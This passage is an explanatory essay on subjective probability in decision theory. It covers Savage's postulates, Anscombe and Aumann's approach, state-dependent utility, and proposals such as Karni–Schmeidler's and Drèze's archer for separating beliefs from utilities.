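| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

As with the walker's umbrella, we could not infer his beliefs or his utilities from his choice among these three acts. Savage therefore asks for his preferences among all the acts we can construct from the same states and outcomes. Each act assigns one of six outcomes to each of two states, so there are 36 acts, and 33 of them are imaginary. The number grows quickly in larger problems. Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, describe a problem with eight states, four outcomes and three acts that the agent can perform. She must rank those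 three together with 65,533 others.

### Savage's postulates

Savage assumes that the agent's preferences among all these acts obey seven postulates. In plain words, they are:

1. Ordering: her preferences are complete and transitive.
2. The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which act she prefers.
3. Stable ranking of outcomes: if she prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers it on the assumption that a given event occurs, for any event she does not dismiss as negligible.
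4. Stable bets: if she would rather win one prize on rain than on a late train, she would also rather win any other desirable prize on rain than on a late train.
5. Non-triviality: there are at least two outcomes between which she is not indifferent.
6. Small events: if she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing the outcome of either act in any one of them would not alter her preference.
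7. Dominance: if, given some event, she likes an act at least as much as getting for certain any outcome that a second act might have there, she likes it at least as much as the second act given that event.

Schmeidler and Wakker point out that anyone who maximises expected utility, with a single utility for each outcome, satisfies all of these axioms except non-triviality and small events. Non-triviality ensures that there is something to measure, and small events ensures that the scale is fine enough to measure it. The sure-thing principle plays the same role here as the independence axiom does in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, and Allais's choices violate it.

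### From bets to probabilities to utilities

Savage first ranks events by likelihood. If the walker prefers "the ticket if it rains, nothing if not" to "the ticket if the train is late, nothing if not", she thinks rain is more likely than a late train. The stable-bets postulate ensures that we would get the same answer with any other prize. The sure-thing principle ensures that adding a third event that overlaps with neither to both does not change which she thinks more likely.

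A ranking of events by likelihood may fit many sets of probabilities, or none. If an agent ranks only rain and dry weather, and thinks dry weather more likely, any probability of rain below 0.5 fits. In 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a ranking with only five states that obeys all the usual rules for comparing likelihoods but fits no probabilities.

The small-events postulate solves both problems by requiring infinitely many states. A decision problem with only two states can still meet this requirement if we describe the world in more detail. Savage notes that "the brown egg is rotten" is one state if we consider only that egg, but a set of 2,048 states if we consider the whole dozen.

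We can therefore add ten tosses of a coin to the walker's states. Suppose her bets show that she regards all 1,024 possible sequences as equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 307 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 308 of them than on rain, her probability of rain lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008. More tosses would narrow the range further. Nobody has to tell her that the coin is fair, since we use only her own preferences.

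Savage's proof works without a coin. It divides an event into two parts and a remainder, chosen so that neither part is more likely than the other part and the remainder together, then repeatedly shrinks the remainder by at least half. Dividing events this way gives him as many almost equally likely pieces as he wants, and counting pieces gives the only probability function that fits the ranking. To eliminate the remainder, he has to allow infinitely many events to combine into one, a requirement he found peculiar.

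Gaifman and Liu prove that Savage did not need it. They keep many small remainders and shrink them together without eliminating them. An agent can therefore satisfy Savage's first six postulates without giving any event a probability of exactly 1/2. Ramsey's method could not start with such an agent, but her bets would still determine all her probabilities.

Once we have the probabilities, we can treat any act with finitely many outcomes as a lottery and find utilities in much the same way as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. A constant act replaces a sure outcome, and an event with a derived probability replaces a known chance. The dominance postulate extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

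Savage proved that an agent whose preferences obey his seven postulates ranks acts by expected utility. Her probability function is unique if we require utilities to be the same in every state, and her utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation.

In practice, nobody has to rank thousands of imaginary acts first. Schmeidler and Wakker's example is a market vendor who can buy 50 portions of ice cream at $1 each. In good weather she will sell them all at $2 each, and in bad weather she will sell none. If she is convinced that she could in principle rank all the acts as Savage requires, she can skip the ranking and estimate her probabilities and utilities directly. She should order the ice cream if

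*P*(good weather) × *U*($50) + *P*(bad weather) × *U*(−$50) > *U*($0)

If her utility is proportional to money, she should order whenever good weather is more likely than not.

Gaifman and Liu think people normally reason from beliefs and utilities to preferences. The man with the eggs considers how likely the sixth egg is to be good and how much he minds washing a saucer, and forms his preference from that. The theorem derives probabilities and utilities from preferences, but they think its purpose is to justify his way of reasoning, by showing that if the postulates are reasonable requirements on preferences, deciding by probabilities and utilities is reasonable too.

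### Anscombe and Aumann's shortcut

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a much simpler proof by assuming that the agent already knows some probabilities. In their theory, an act assigns each state a lottery with known chances. They describe this as a horse race in which the winning horse determines which roulette wheel the agent spins. For the walker, an act might give a 50 per cent chance of the concert ticket if it rains and a 20 per cent chance if it does not.

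HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* explains that we can mix two acts by mixing their lotteries in each state. This lets us apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms directly to acts. The roulette wheel provides the fine scale for which Savage needed infinitely many states, so a finite number is enough. For example, if the walker is indifferent between getting the ticket if it rains and a spin that wins it 30 per cent of the time, her probability of rain is 0.3.

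The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone do not justify that last step, because they imply only that the value of an act is a sum with one term for each state. Suppose the ticket adds 3 to the sum if she gets it in the rain and 7 if she gets it in dry weather. Each number reflects both how likely she thinks that weather is and how much the ticket would be worth to her in it.

To separate beliefs from utilities, Anscombe and Aumann need an axiom of state independence. If the agent prefers to receive one lottery rather than another in a particular state, with everything else unchanged, she must also prefer it in every other state she considers possible. Suppose that in the rain the walker is indifferent between a book and a 50 per cent chance of the ticket. The axiom requires her to be indifferent between them in dry weather too, so the book adds half as much as the ticket in each state, 1.5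 in the rain and 3.5 in the dry. The amounts that any prize adds in the rain and in the dry are then in the same ratio, 3 to 7. We can treat this ratio as her beliefs, 0.3 and 0.7, which leaves a utility of 10 for the ticket and 5 for the book. If the book had added 1.5 in the rain and 5 in the dry, no single pair of probabilities would have fitted both prizes while giving each prize the same utility in both states.

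This proof is easier than Savage's, but it requires the agent to accept the roulette wheel's chances as her own probabilities, whereas Savage derives all her probabilities from her preferences. Schmeidler and Wakker therefore place the theory between Savage's and von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

### When the value of an outcome depends on the state

Savage's theorem also separates beliefs from utilities by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state, which is often false. Schmeidler and Wakker give the example of a family's income, which may matter more or less depending on whether the head of the family is alive.

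The stable-ranking postulate excludes the simplest cases, such as someone who prefers an umbrella in the rain and sunglasses in the dry. The stable-bets postulate excludes some subtler ones. Suppose someone thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. An umbrella is worth 6 to her in the rain and 3 in the dry, and sunglasses are worth 1 in the rain and 2 in the dry. She prefers the umbrella in either weather, so her ranking is stable. But she would rather win an umbrella if it rains (an expected utility of 3) than if it is dry (1.5), and she would rather win sunglasses if it is dry (1) than if it rains (0.5). Her bets on umbrellas suggest that she thinks rain is more likely, while her bets on sunglasses suggest that she thinks dry weather is.

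Savage handles such cases by describing the outcomes more carefully. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, discuss his example of a woman going on a picnic with friends who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. She does not know whether the picnic will be near water or a tennis court. If the outcomes are "owning a bathing suit" and "owning a racket", her preference between them depends on where the picnic is. Savage therefore says the outcomes should be experiences, such as a refreshing swim with her friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while they swim.

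This makes the value of each outcome independent of the state, but Savage's proof also needs a constant act for every outcome. There must be an act that gives her a refreshing swim wherever the picnic takes place, even if there is no water nearby, and another that has her watching her friends swim beside a tennis court. The more fully we describe an outcome, the more likely it is to be possible only in certain states, but if we leave the details out, its value may depend on the state.

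The same problem affects most of the examples so far. A constant act that leaves the walker soaked must do so even on a dry day. One of the imaginary acts in the egg example makes a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu accept that a person can imagine such a miracle, but they object that the theory also requires him to rank it against the acts he can perform. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* makes the same objection to an act that would let the agent determine by a coin flip whether there is a nuclear attack.

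Impossible acts are especially awkward for Savage because he thought it very important that a person's decisions between acts should, at least in principle, determine what she prefers, and he objected to relying on introspection. Nobody can ever choose a swim where there is no water, so the only way to find out how a person ranks that swim is to ask her.

One possible reply is to replace each outcome with a sum of money that the agent considers equally good, since money can be paid in any state. Gaifman and Liu doubt that there is a clear sum equivalent to an omelette for a man who has to finish making one. They also think that using money in this way gives up the theory's main attraction, its ability to evaluate outcomes other than winning or losing money or goods. Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids constant acts by attaching both probabilities and utilities to propositions.

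### Making do with two constant acts

Gaifman and Liu try to keep Savage's framework without most of the impossible acts. They observe that his derivation of probabilities uses only two constant acts, one better than the other. Savage needs the other constant acts only to derive utilities, which Gaifman and Liu derive in another way.

For the walker, the two constant acts could be getting the concert ticket and getting nothing. The concert is indoors next month, so tomorrow's weather makes no difference to either. We infer from her bets for the ticket that her probability of dry weather is 0.7. To find her utility for the hands-free dry walk without asking her to imagine it in the rain, we consider an act that gives her this walk if it is dry and nothing if it rains. We then find an event *E* such that she would be equally happy with the ticket if *E* occurs and nothing otherwise. If her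 probability of *E* is 0.42, the act is worth 0.42 × 10 = 4.2. All of that value comes from the walk, which has a 0.7 chance of happening, so the walk's utility is 4.2 / 0.7 = 6.

(The formula in the 2018 paper looks for *E* only among the states in which the outcome occurs. This must be a slip, because an outcome much better than the ticket would get the same utility as the ticket if it were unlikely enough. The 2015 paper allows *E* to be any event.)

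The 2018 result covers only acts with finitely many possible outcomes. Savage considered this restriction and rejected it. He admitted that it might seem harmless in practice, since we could round the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond and still have finitely many possibilities. But he thought the same argument would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu answer that his theory is meant to explain what subjective probability is, so it only has to cover choices that people could face. This limitation seems minor, and their 2015 paper recovers some of the infinite cases.

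A more serious problem is that most outcomes no longer need to have a stable value. Savage's third and fourth postulates compare constant acts, so if there are only two of these, the postulates restrict only the values of getting the ticket and getting nothing. They allow the hands-free walk to be worth 6 on a cool day and 8 on a warm one. Gaifman and Liu accepted this in 2015 and let the utility of an outcome depend on the event in which it occurs. The walker may then prefer one of two acts even though both offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The 2018 paper gives each outcome a single utility again, but two constant acts don't guarantee that such a utility exists, so its existence is a further assumption.

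The method still relies on each of the two remaining constant acts having the same value in every state. If rain made the walker value the concert more, she would be keener to bet on rain, and we would overestimate how likely she thinks rain is.

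## Why do choices alone not fix the beliefs?

We cannot in general tell from the walker's preferences whether rain changes what the concert ticket is worth to her, even if she ranks all of Savage's acts and her ranking obeys all seven of his postulates.

### Changing the beliefs without changing the choices

To find an act's expected utility, we multiply the probability of each state by the act's utility in that state and add up the products. The walker's ranking of her acts depends only on these products. If we double the probability of a state and halve every utility in it, the products stay the same.

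More generally, let *P* and *U* be a belief function and a utility function that fit an agent's preferences, and suppose *P* gives every state a probability above zero. Take any other belief function *Q* that does so too. (Decision theorists say that such functions have full support.) Now let the utility of an outcome *o* depend on the state *s* in which it occurs:

*V*(*o*, *s*) = *U*(*o*) × *P*(*s*) / *Q*(*s*)

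Then *Q*(*s*) × *V*(*o*, *s*) = *P*(*s*) × *U*(*o*) for every outcome in every state. Every act has the same expected utility under *Q* and *V* as under *P* and *U*, so both pairs fit the agent's preferences equally well.

For example, we can raise the walker's probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.6. We multiply her utilities in the rain by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and her utilities in the dry by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75.

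| | Rain (*Q* = 0.6) | Dry (*Q* = 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 3 | 14 | 7.4 |
| Leave it | 0 | 17.5 | 7.0 |

The two totals are the same as before, so she still takes the umbrella.

The new numbers make the value of the same prize depend on the weather. They could look like an ordinary change of taste, because each outcome in this table occurs in only one kind of weather, but she can win the concert ticket in either. The ticket was worth 10 to her in both, and it is now worth 5 in the rain and 17.5 in the dry. A bet that wins the ticket if it rains is worth 3 on either description (0.3 × 10 or 0.6 × 5), and a bet that wins it if the weather is dry is worth 7 (0.7 × 10 or 0.4 × 17.5). We took such bets as evidence that her probability of rain was 0.3. But someone who thought rain more likely than not, and who had less use for a ticket after a wet day, would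 bet in exactly the same way. This would be an odd attitude to an indoor concert next month, but her bets don't rule it out.

Savage's theorem remains true, because only one belief function fits the walker's preferences if utilities must be the same in every state. But that requirement is hard to justify. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) quotes the economist Edi Karni, who describes it as a convention that the axioms do not imply and that has no consequences for choice. Savage's postulates about stable rankings and stable bets do not justify it, because they restrict only preferences. The walker's preferences are the same on both descriptions, so if they satisfy the postulates on one, they satisfy them on the other.

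We could even give every agent the same beliefs. If an agent gives each of ten states some chance of occurring, we can set all ten probabilities to 0.1 and adjust the utilities so that its choices stay the same. Two forecasters who bet on opposite sides of every question would then agree about how likely everything is, and differ only in which states they most want money in.

Ramsey's coin has the same problem. Baccelli shows that the walker's indifference between winning the ticket on heads and winning it on tails also fits a probability of 1/3 for heads, if every prize is worth 3/2 as much to her when the coin lands heads and 3/4 as much when it lands tails. The ticket then adds 1/3 × 15 = 5 to her expected utility if she wins it on heads, and 2/3 × 7.5 = 5 if she wins it on tails. Ramsey excludes this by assuming that the coin makes no difference to the value of anything else. The assumption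 is reasonable for a coin, but we did not learn it from her bets.

The adjustment preserves more about her utilities than about her beliefs. It multiplies every utility in a given state by the same number, so the order of the outcomes in that state and the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same. A book that was halfway between the ticket and nothing is still halfway between them, at 2.5 out of 5 in the rain and 8.75 out of 17.5 in the dry. Her aversion to risk also stays the same. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, notes that most decision theorists want nothing more from a measure of utility, unless they also hope to measure beliefs or to compare one person's utility with another's. We lose the comparison between a ticket in the rain and a ticket in the dry, which we need to infer her beliefs from her bets.

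Baccelli argued in 2019 that, under certain assumptions, theories other than expected utility face a lesser form of the problem that choices alone do not fix beliefs, although most decision theorists have assumed that they face the same problem. A possible reason can be seen in Buchak's theory, where a state's weight depends partly on how its outcome ranks among the others. Multiplying the utilities in one state can change that ranking, and so change the agent's choices.

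### Dollars and yen

In the umbrella example, one description is much more natural than the other. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), gave an example in which neither description is more natural. An agent can bet on which of three states will hold tomorrow, with a dollar worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. She values money in proportion to what it will buy.

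One theorist offers her bets in dollars, and she is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first state, the second or the third. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, she must think the three states equally likely.

Another theorist offers her bets in yen. A prize of 100 yen is worth $1 in the first state, $0.80 in the second and about $0.67 in the third. She is indifferent between 100 yen in the first state, 125 yen in the second and 150 yen in the third, because each is worth $1. If a yen is worth the same to her in every state, her probabilities must be in the ratio 1/100 : 1/125 : 1/150, or 15 : 12 : 10. Dividing each number by their total, 37, gives the last column of the table.

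| State | Probability from dollar bets | Probability from yen bets |
|---|---|---|
| $1 = 100 yen | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| $1 = 125 yen | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| $1 = 150 yen | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

The two theorists disagree about the agent's beliefs only because one assumed that the dollar has the same value in every state and the other assumed that the yen does. She didn't change her mind between the interviews, her bets in each currency are coherent, and both theorists applied the standard method correctly.

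If we offered her prizes in both currencies, she would be indifferent about which state she won a dollar in but not about which state she won 100 yen in, which violates the stable-bets postulate. We could conclude that at least one of the currencies changes in value for her from state to state, but not which one. If she plans to spend her winnings in euros, both may change.

### The surgeon and his wife

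The best-known example comes from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987 as an appendix to an essay by the economist Jacques Drèze. A man's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. We want to know how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed.

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) makes the man, Mr Smith, a surgeon who knows the operation his wife is considering. She wants his honest opinion of her chances, and may use it to decide whether to have the operation. She asks a decision theorist to find out what he believes, and the theorist offers him bets of up to $100 on success or failure. Mr Smith maximises expected utility, and if his wife survives, *x* dollars have a utility of *x* to him. Baccelli considers four ways he might value money if she dies.

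| Mr Smith, if his wife dies | Utility of *x* dollars | His actual probability of success | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | It depends on the stakes |
| Ascetic | −*x* | 2/3 | Failure is less likely than something impossible |
| Devastated | the same for every *x* | 1/2 | Success is certain |
| Downhearted | *x*/2 | 1/2 | Success has a probability of 2/3 |

If his wife died, the cautious husband would give up his ambitious projects without her support, and so become more averse to risk. If the prize is $100, he would rather bet on success, which is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, than on failure, which is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the prize is 25 cents, he would rather bet on failure, which is worth 0.5 × √0.25 = 0.25, than on success, which is worth 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. This violates the stable-bets postulate, and the theorist cannot say which event he thinks more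 likely. He is not irrational, because rationality does not require his attitude to risk to be the same whether or not his wife dies, as the postulate does. Here Savage only partly improved on his predecessor Bruno de Finetti, whose method worked for agents who are neutral towards risk. Savage's method allows any attitude to risk, so long as the agent has the same one in every state.

We can still predict what the cautious husband will do. According to *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999), if we drop the stable-bets postulate from Savage's system, the value of an outcome can depend on the state. We can then give each sum of money a value in each state and add these values up, without splitting any of them into a probability and a utility. That might be enough for an insurer who wants to know which policies Mr Smith will buy, but it doesn't tell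 his wife how likely he thinks each state is.

If the operation fails and his wife dies, the ascetic husband would devote the rest of his life to prayer, and money would only get in his way. A dollar is worth 1 to him if the operation succeeds and −1 if it fails. Before the operation, he gives success a probability of 2/3, so he prefers a certain dollar to nothing, because 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. On the assumption that his wife dies, he prefers nothing to a dollar, and this reversal breaks the stable-ranking postulate. His bets are stable, since he ranks events in the same order whatever the stakes, but the order makes no sense. A dollar bet on something impossible is worth 0 to him and a dollar bet on failure is worth −1/3, so he seems to think the impossible event is more likely. Baccelli believes nobody had previously pointed out that an agent can break the stable-ranking postulate without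 breaking the stable-bets one.

The cautious and ascetic husbands each violate a postulate, so the theorist has some warning. The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so the theorist has no warning and will give Mrs Smith a precise but wrong answer.

Mr Smith thinks his wife's operation is as likely to fail as to succeed. If it fails, she will die and nothing will matter to him, including any money he wins, so he would rather have a cent if it succeeds than $100 if it fails. Savage calls an event null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in what happens if the event occurs, and his theorem gives every null event a probability of zero. A theorist who infers Mr Smith's beliefs from his choices will therefore wrongly conclude that he is certain the operation will succeed.

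Baccelli distinguishes two reasons why an event may be null. It is cognitively null if the agent gives it zero probability, and conatively null if she does not care which outcome she gets in it. Both reasons produce the same preferences, but Savage treats every null event as cognitively null. Savage could not avoid the problem by requiring agents to care about their outcomes in every event, because his postulates imply that each single state is null.

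Null states also give us more freedom to change the beliefs. A state that is not null must have a probability above zero, but a null state can have any probability below 1 if every outcome in it is equally good. We therefore cannot tell from the walker's preferences which null states she has ruled out and which she doesn't care what happens in.

If his wife died, the downhearted husband would carry on but enjoy everything half as much. He thinks success and failure equally likely, so a bet that pays *x* dollars on success is worth *x*/2 to him, and a bet that pays the same on failure is worth *x*/4. The theorist concludes that he thinks success twice as likely as failure and reports a probability of 2/3. A husband who really did believe this, and who would enjoy money just as much if his wife died, would rank every act the same way. The theorist can safely tell Mrs Smith only that her husband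 has not ruled out either result.

Similar mistakes could occur outside decision theory. Baccelli imagines someone who asks a political expert in a distant country to bet on an election. The expert thinks a certain candidate will win, but she will bet on his opponent because she regards his victory as such a disaster that no sum of money would matter to her afterwards. Insurers who cover epidemics or terrorist attacks have few statistics, so they usually depend on expert opinion, and the practical methods for extracting an expert's probabilities rest on theorems like Savage's.

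The description with stable utilities predicts every bet as accurately as any other, so someone who only wants to predict bets can reasonably settle for it. But Mrs Smith needs more than that, because she wants to know whether to have the operation.

### Savage's reply

Savage replied, as he did about the picnic, that the example describes the outcomes badly. Mr Smith stands to receive either "$50, and the operation has succeeded" or "$50, and the operation has failed", rather than just "$50", and these two outcomes can have different utilities. The cautious and ascetic husbands then no longer break any postulates, because they value different outcomes differently instead of changing their attitudes to money from state to state.

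The drawback of including the state in every outcome is that it creates many impossible acts, such as one that gives Mr Smith "$50, and the operation has succeeded" when the operation has failed. With two states, only a quarter of the acts are possible, and with ten states, only one in ten billion is.

Gaifman and Liu's objection to ranking such acts is especially serious here, because the theorist needs the acts to measure Mr Smith's beliefs. Savage's method compares two events by offering the same prize on each. But if the prize is "$50, and the operation has succeeded", Mr Smith can win it only if the operation succeeds. To compare success with failure, the theorist would have to ask whether he would rather have a successful operation if the operation succeeds or if it fails. Restricting him to possible acts avoids this absurd question, but it also rules out every bet that offers the same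 prize on both events.

Baccelli also objects that Savage's reply removes the problem by definition. Savage presented stable rankings and stable bets as postulates, conditions that someone's preferences might fail to meet. If we may add the state to the outcome whenever preferences violate these postulates, no preferences could count against them. The reply also rules out uncontroversial assumptions, such as the standard one in insurance economics that the value of money to a person depends on her health.

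A defender of Savage could answer that the utilities of the more fully described outcomes still reflect a widower's attitude to money.

We can describe the outcomes in more detail, but this does not give us Mr Smith's beliefs. Even if he ranked all the impossible acts, we could raise the probability of one state and reduce every utility in it without changing his ranking, as we did with the umbrella. A longer description makes it more plausible that an outcome has the same value wherever it occurs, but we still cannot check this from his preferences. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, whom Baccelli quotes, called the assumption of stable utilities "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

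### When beliefs and utilities depend on the act

So far, the agent's probabilities have been the same whichever act she considers. But some agents think their acts affect which state occurs. A manager may believe that working harder makes high profits more likely, and she also dislikes the extra effort, so both her probabilities and her utilities depend on her act. If only the probabilities varied, her preferences would generally violate Savage's postulates. Baccelli shows that if the utilities vary too, the two effects can cancel out, so that her preferences satisfy every postulate.

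Such a case is easiest to produce with a different belief function for each act. For example, a superstitious walker might think that carrying an umbrella brings rain. She puts the probability of rain at 0.6 if she takes the umbrella and 0.1 if she leaves it. If she takes it, her utilities are 3 if it rains and 14 if it stays dry, as in the earlier table. If she leaves it, they are 0 if it rains and 10 × 0.7/0.9 ≈ 7.78 if it stays dry. The expected utilities are still 7.4 for taking it and 7.0 for leaving it, so she makes the same choice as the original walker.

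The superstitious walker's utilities depend on both the weather and her act. Baccelli gives another example, in which utilities depend only on the act. It has three states and two acts, which pay the following sums.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 49 | 25 | 1 |
| *g* | 2 | 2 | 32 |

On one description, the agent gives the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and the utility of a sum of money equals the amount. Then *f* is as good as getting 25 for sure and *g* is as good as getting 8 for sure, so she prefers *f*.

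On the other description, her probabilities are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 if she chooses *f*, and the utility of a sum is its square root. The average utility of *f* is (12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5, which is the utility of a certain 25. If she chooses *g*, her probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and the utility of a sum is its logarithm to base 2. The average utility of *g* is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 5 = 3, which is the utility of a certain 8. (We have to compare the certain sums, because the averages of 5 and 3 are on different scales.)

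The new probabilities are more favourable to the agent. Her chance of the best prize rises from 20 to about 34 per cent with *f*, and from 20 to 50 per cent with *g*. The new utility functions level off as the sums get larger, which Baccelli interprets as the disutility of the effort she puts into improving her chances. This disutility exactly offsets the improvement, so an observer sees the same preferences as before.

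In this example, the agent's preferences fix neither her beliefs nor her utilities. When we let utility depend only on the state, the agent's attitude to risk stayed the same. Here, the same preferences fit both a risk-neutral agent and a risk-averse agent who is more averse when she considers *g* than when she considers *f*. The example also complicates a remedy proposed by Drèze and Karni, studying agents who believe they can influence the events they bet on, because such an agent may still bet exactly like someone who believes she has no influence.

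## What further evidence would separate beliefs from utilities?

Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along", according to Tsakas's *Belief identification by proxy* (2025). Anything better would have to distinguish Mr Smith, who thinks his wife's operation is as likely to succeed as fail, from a husband who accepts the same bets but thinks success is twice as likely as failure.

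### Asking about likelihood

The simplest remedy is to ask Mr Smith whether success or failure is more likely. In 1970 the statistician Morris DeGroot took such judgements as basic. In his theory, the agent ranks events by likelihood and can compare any event with an evenly spread random draw, such as a fair spinner. If Mr Smith thinks success is exactly as likely as the spinner stopping in a given half of the dial, his probability of success is 1/2. Unlike Savage's bets, these comparisons involve no prizes, so they do not depend on what money is worth to him in each state.

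If we ask Mr Smith how likely his wife is to survive, we have to trust his answer, and he might exaggerate her chances to comfort her. According to Baccelli, economists prefer to infer beliefs from preferences partly because they want the beliefs on which a person is ready to act. We could pay Mr Smith for an accurate answer, but the payment would depend on whether his wife survives, so his answer would again reflect how much he values money in each case.

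### Comparing outcomes in different states

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking for more preferences instead. Mr Smith ranks lotteries with stated probabilities over outcomes that include the state, such as "$100, and the operation has failed". Since each lottery specifies the chance of success, his own opinion of that chance does not affect his ranking. Baccelli sets out the method in three steps, which we can apply to the downhearted husband.

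1. Find out how much each prize adds to the value of his ordinary bets. He is indifferent between winning $50 if the operation succeeds and winning $100 if it fails. He values money in proportion to its amount in either case, so $100 adds twice as much on success as on failure. We can call these amounts 2 and 1. Each is a probability multiplied by a utility.
2. Measure the utilities with the hypothetical lotteries. Set the best outcome, "$100, and the operation has succeeded", at 1, and the worst, "$0, and the operation has failed", at 0. Suppose he regards "$0, and the operation has succeeded" as equal to a 0.75 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and "$100, and the operation has failed" as equal to a 0.125 chance. Then $100 is worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 to him if his wife lives and 0.125 if she dies.
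3. Divide the amounts from step 1 by the utilities from step 2. Since 2/0.25 and 1/0.125 are both 8, he thinks success and failure equally likely.

For the hopeful husband, step 1 gives the same result, but $100 might be worth 0.2 to him in both cases. Dividing then gives 10 and 5, so his probability of success is 2/3. Both men would much rather their wives lived, but this does not affect the measurement, which uses only the value of extra money in each state.

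The division makes sense only if a husband's hypothetical preferences about money in each state match the preferences behind his bets. If they do, the method also works for the cautious and ascetic husbands. It cannot find the devastated husband's probability. Money is worth nothing to him after a failure, so the prospect of winning $100 in that state adds nothing to the value of a bet for him. The method then divides zero by zero, which does not determine the probability. But the theorist learns that he is indifferent to money after a failure, and so does not mistake him for someone who is certain of success.

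The main objection is that no real choice corresponds to these comparisons. To choose between "$100, and the operation has succeeded" and "$0, and the operation has failed", Mr Smith would need to have both his wife's survival and her death on offer. Some of the comparisons are less strange. If two lotteries both give success the probability that he actually gives it, choosing between them is like choosing between ordinary bets. If both give it some other probability, we are asking what he would choose if he believed that. But step 2 compares lotteries that give success different probabilities, and nobody chooses between having one belief and having another. An earlier theory, published by Karni and Schmeidler with Karl Vind in 1983, avoided such comparisons but did not fix the beliefs uniquely.

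Savage's reply to Aumann required impossible acts. Karni and Schmeidler use only possible outcomes but ask for impossible choices between them. Baccelli argues that we need some evidence of this sort to find the beliefs of an expected-utility maximiser who cannot influence the states, because the downhearted and hopeful husbands make all the same choices. Even the claim that money is worth the same to a husband whether his wife lives or dies is about his hypothetical preferences.

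Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) also use comparisons across states to separate beliefs from utilities, in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They study utilities that depend on what would have happened under other decisions. For example, a doctor may think it worse to cause a death with an experimental drug than to fail to prevent one by withholding it. In their theory, a state describes how the patients in a population would fare under each treatment. If we see only how the doctor ranks treatments within one state, many combinations of utilities and beliefs fit her rankings. If she also ranks treatments given in one state against treatments given in another, and her preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, her utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation.

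An example from Koch and colleagues shows what preferences between treatments within a single population can miss. Suppose a doctor's utility is the number of available treatments under which her patient would survive. This number is the same whichever treatment she gives, so she is indifferent between treatments in every population. Only a comparison between populations reveals that she cares about anything. Koch and colleagues note that people sometimes face such comparisons, as when a budget covers a programme in only one of two cities, but Mr Smith has no similar way to choose between a world where his wife lives and one where she dies.

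### Letting the agent influence the states

Jacques Drèze found that a person's influence over the events he bets on can help us to identify his beliefs, even though it seems to make his bets a poor guide to them. Drèze imagined an archer who bets on whether he will hit a target. If we offer the archer $100 for a miss, he can miss on purpose, however good he thinks his aim is.

Suppose the archer thinks he has a 0.8 chance of hitting the target when he tries to hit it and 0.1 when he tries to miss. He is a bad loser, so a dollar is worth 1 to him after a hit and only 1/2 after a miss. We know none of this, but we can offer him bets with different prizes to find out how much a dollar in each state adds to a bet's value for him.

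| | Dollar after a hit | Dollar after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that make him try to hit | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Bets that make him try to miss | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Each number is the probability of the state multiplied by the value of a dollar in it. Let *h* be the value of a dollar after a hit and *m* its value after a miss. Dividing by these values gives the probabilities, which must add up to 1 in each row:

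0.80/*h* + 0.10/*m* = 1

0.10/*h* + 0.45/*m* = 1

The only solution is *h* = 1 and *m* = 1/2, which gives his probabilities of a hit as 0.8 and 0.1. If he had no influence, we would have only one equation for two unknowns. For example, *h* = 1.6 and *m* = 0.2 also fit the first row alone, with a hit probability of 0.5.

With more states, we need more equations. Baccelli's condition is that there are as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states. In one of his examples, an agent can give the second of three states a probability of 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, but the third state is always three times as likely as the first. Her choices would fit equally well if the first and third states were always equally likely and a dollar were worth three times as much in the third as in the first. In general, we cannot learn the relative likelihood of two states from an agent's choices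 if she cannot change it.

The argument assumes that the agent's utilities do not depend on her act and that influencing the states takes no more effort in one direction than in another. Without these assumptions, the disutility of the agent's efforts can exactly hide their effect on her chances, as in the last example of the previous section. Many experts also have no influence over what we want to ask them about. Mr Smith is not performing the operation, and an economic forecaster does not control the economy.

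### Giving up expected utility

Baccelli argued in 2019 that influence is not necessary. We could solve for the archer's beliefs because he evaluates different bets with different probabilities, and some agents do this without influencing anything. An agent who follows maxmin expected utility has a range of probabilities and evaluates each act by the least favourable one. A walker whose probability of rain ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 uses 0.2 for a bet on rain and 0.5 for a bet on dry weather, which again gives us two equations. The weights in Buchak's theory also change from act to act.

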